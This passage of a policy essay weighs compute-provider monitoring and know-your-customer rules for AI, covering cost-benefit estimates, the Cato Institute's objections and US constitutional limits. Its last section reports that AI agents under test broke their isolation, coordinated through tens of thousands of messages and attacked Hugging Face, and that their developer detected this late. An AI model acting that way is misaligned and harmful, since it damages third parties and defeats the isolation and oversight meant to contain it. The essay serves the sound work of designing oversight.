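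A low yield isn't a sufficient reason to reject a system meant to stop rare disasters. Critics of bank monitoring can reasonably compare the number of reports with the number of convictions, because laundering cases are numerous and most do limited harm. That comparison would be misleading if a single event caused nearly all the harm.

The large harm doesn't justify the system by itself either, because the chance of a catch may be tiny. Several things have to go right. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone attempts the disaster, and that:

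- 60 percent of attempts use a monitored data center
- the software flags 90 percent of those
- staff recognize 20 percent of the flagged cases as serious
- the authorities act in time in half of the cases that staff recognize

The chance of a catch is then 0.054 percent a year. Multiplying this by $100 billion gives an expected benefit of $54 million, less than half the cost. If staff recognized 60 percent of the serious cases instead of 20 percent, the benefit would be $162 million and the system would be worth having.

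In this example, the result depends more on the reviewers than on the software, which already flags most of the true cases in its data. Reviewers who have closed tens of thousands of false alerts may well close the true one too, as NatWest's investigators did with Fowler Oldfield.

A bank can learn how well its reviewers perform from the many cases it has each year, but a system designed for one disaster in a century has no such cases to learn from. A regulator could plant test cases by having a cooperative customer run a disguised training job without telling the provider's staff. With 100 of these tests a year, staff would see a serious-looking case about once in 600 alerts instead of once in 60,000. This should keep them more attentive, and the regulator could measure how many of the tests they recognized.

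The harm avoided is the most uncertain number in the calculation, so people can justify a system by assuming a small chance of a trillion-dollar disaster or reject it by assuming the disaster is impossible. But officials can compare two designs without estimating the harm if both are meant to prevent the same event. If each report on a large run costs $20,000 in staff and legal work, 340 reports cost $6.8 million, about an eighteenth of the cost of the broad search. The reports would therefore prevent more harm per dollar if they were more than an eighteenth as likely as the search to lead to a catch.

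That comparison favors the reports when the danger comes from a new, very large model. The reports have no chance of helping against an attack that uses a downloaded model on 50 chips, however large the estimated harm.

### The skeptics' case

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, set out eight premises behind know-your-customer (KYC) rules and argued that most fail for AI. Its main example is an AI developer that must track customers who do cybersecurity-related work. The developer asks a client how many accounts it wants, how many will be used for such work, and what the work involves. This example is closer to searching for suspicious workloads than to reporting large runs, so the premises apply differently to the two designs.

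| Cato's premise | Report on every large run | Search for suspicious workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and customers are normally free to choose what records they keep | Not in dispute | Not in dispute |
| Some transactions carry extra risk | Partly true, since larger runs tend to produce more capable models | Unclear until somebody defines them |
| Other remedies are unavailable or inadequate | Uncertain | Uncertain |
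| Knowing more about the customer helps enforcement in time | True if the report arrives before the run ends | Sometimes true |
| The monitor can precisely detect the risky transactions | Largely true, because it counts operations | False with current methods |
| The monitor collects nothing unnecessary, or doesn't misuse it | Mostly true | Doubtful |
| Detection leads to enforcement | Possible with 340 reports | Unlikely with 60,000 alerts |
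| Enforcement serves the common interest | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

Cato's best argument concerns precise detection. In its example, two users enter the same prompt to map a network's exposed services. One is testing the defenses of a rural hospital system, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. The developer can't distinguish them from the prompt alone, so it has to ask who they are. The honest user answers truthfully, and the criminal makes up a similar answer. Cato concludes that KYC would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". A compute provider is in an even worse position than the developer, because it normally can't see the prompt.

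Cato also expects the developer to protect itself by flagging every borderline case, as Takáts's model predicts for banks. Collecting customers' descriptions of their security work in one place could also be dangerous, because a thief would learn which companies were testing which systems and where the weak points were. A list of how many operations each customer used is commercially sensitive, but it wouldn't help anyone break into those systems.

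Evasion is a smaller problem for monitoring frontier training than for monitoring small jobs. Cato points out that users can spread their tasks across accounts, providers or open-weight models on their own hardware, which is easier than splitting cash deposits and harder to notice. This is true of small jobs, but a developer who wants to train a frontier model has far fewer options, and the parts of a split training run usually have to exchange a lot of data.

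Cato also suggests higher penalties, more money for existing enforcement agencies and better cybersecurity, and it wants governments to test these before imposing KYC. Better cybersecurity would help against any attackers, whichever data center they used. But higher penalties deter only people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences. And a government can't learn much about preventing rare disasters by trying one remedy and waiting to see whether a disaster happens.

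Cato's figures on banks are less convincing. Cato says that the reporting system cost $59 billion in one year and generated 28 million reports but only 275 IRS investigations. The cost is close to the survey estimate of more than $60 billion, which is probably too high. The 275 investigations presumably include only those that reports started, not the many more that reports helped.

Cato thinks KYC checks may still make sense when a developer gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable models. Those partners are easy to identify, and knowing who they are is less restrictive than refusing them access. A report on the few largest training runs has some of the same advantages, though Cato doesn't endorse one.

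#### Facts and opinions in US law

Lu reaches a similar distinction through constitutional law. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. Under a test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. A report that a customer trained a model on a certain date with a certain amount of computing would probably pass this test.

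A report that a customer's model might be used for malicious purposes probably wouldn't qualify for this lenient test. The provider would have to judge what the model is for, what counts as malicious, and whether the model could be used that way. Lu argues that these judgments may not be purely factual, so a court could apply a stricter standard.

The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, gives computing customers little privacy protection for usage figures that the provider already has, much as it gives bank customers none for the bank's records. Lu thinks computing customers have a better claim to privacy for their encrypted code and data. Requiring providers to build a way around that encryption would also raise a free-speech problem, because courts have treated some computer code as speech.

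These arguments concern US law, and no court has applied them to a compute monitoring rule. US banks have had to report suspicions since 1996, so a duty to do so isn't obviously unlawful. But a bank can see the payments it reports, while a compute provider would often have to give an opinion about something it can't read.

Reports on large runs do well on both Cato's premises and Lu's distinction, but Lu also identifies their weakness. The facts that are easiest to measure and raise the fewest privacy concerns, such as the number of operations, may not be the ones most closely related to the danger.

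### When the customer isn't the one acting

KYC is based on the assumption that the person who opened the account decides how to use it. This can fail in banking, for example when a thief steals a customer's password. In computing, it can also fail if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions) uses its operator's account for something the operator never intended, even though the operator has passed the identity check.

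Something like this happened between July 11 and 13, 2026, when attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack during a test of their cyber abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

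OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim had made it public. An identity check wouldn't have helped, since everyone knew who OpenAI was. A report on large training runs wouldn't have helped either, because the size of a training run triggers it, and the agents did their damage by acting during a test.

A search for suspicious behavior might have found them. But OpenAI could read its agents' messages and knew what the test was supposed to involve, while an outside provider would have had little more than power and traffic measurements. If OpenAI took until July 20 with that extra information, an outside provider probably wouldn't have been faster. This single incident can't show how often developers miss such behavior or how quickly they would find it next time.

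A bank hides a suspicious activity report (SAR) from the customer because the customer is the suspect. The same secrecy would be a mistake when an AI agent is misusing a company's account. The company is more likely to be a victim, or at least to want the agent stopped, and it can often stop the agent faster than any government agency can. The provider should therefore immediately contact a responsible person at the company, by telephone or another channel that the agent can't answer.

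Providers could also ask that person to confirm unusually large new jobs before they start. Confirming five such jobs a month would be very little work for a customer with 10,000 chips. Confirmation wouldn't stop a company that planned the misuse itself, and it wouldn't reveal an agent that did something harmful inside an approved job, as OpenAI's agents did during an approved test. To detect that, somebody has to monitor what the agents do, and the developer has much better information for doing so than the company that rents out the chips.
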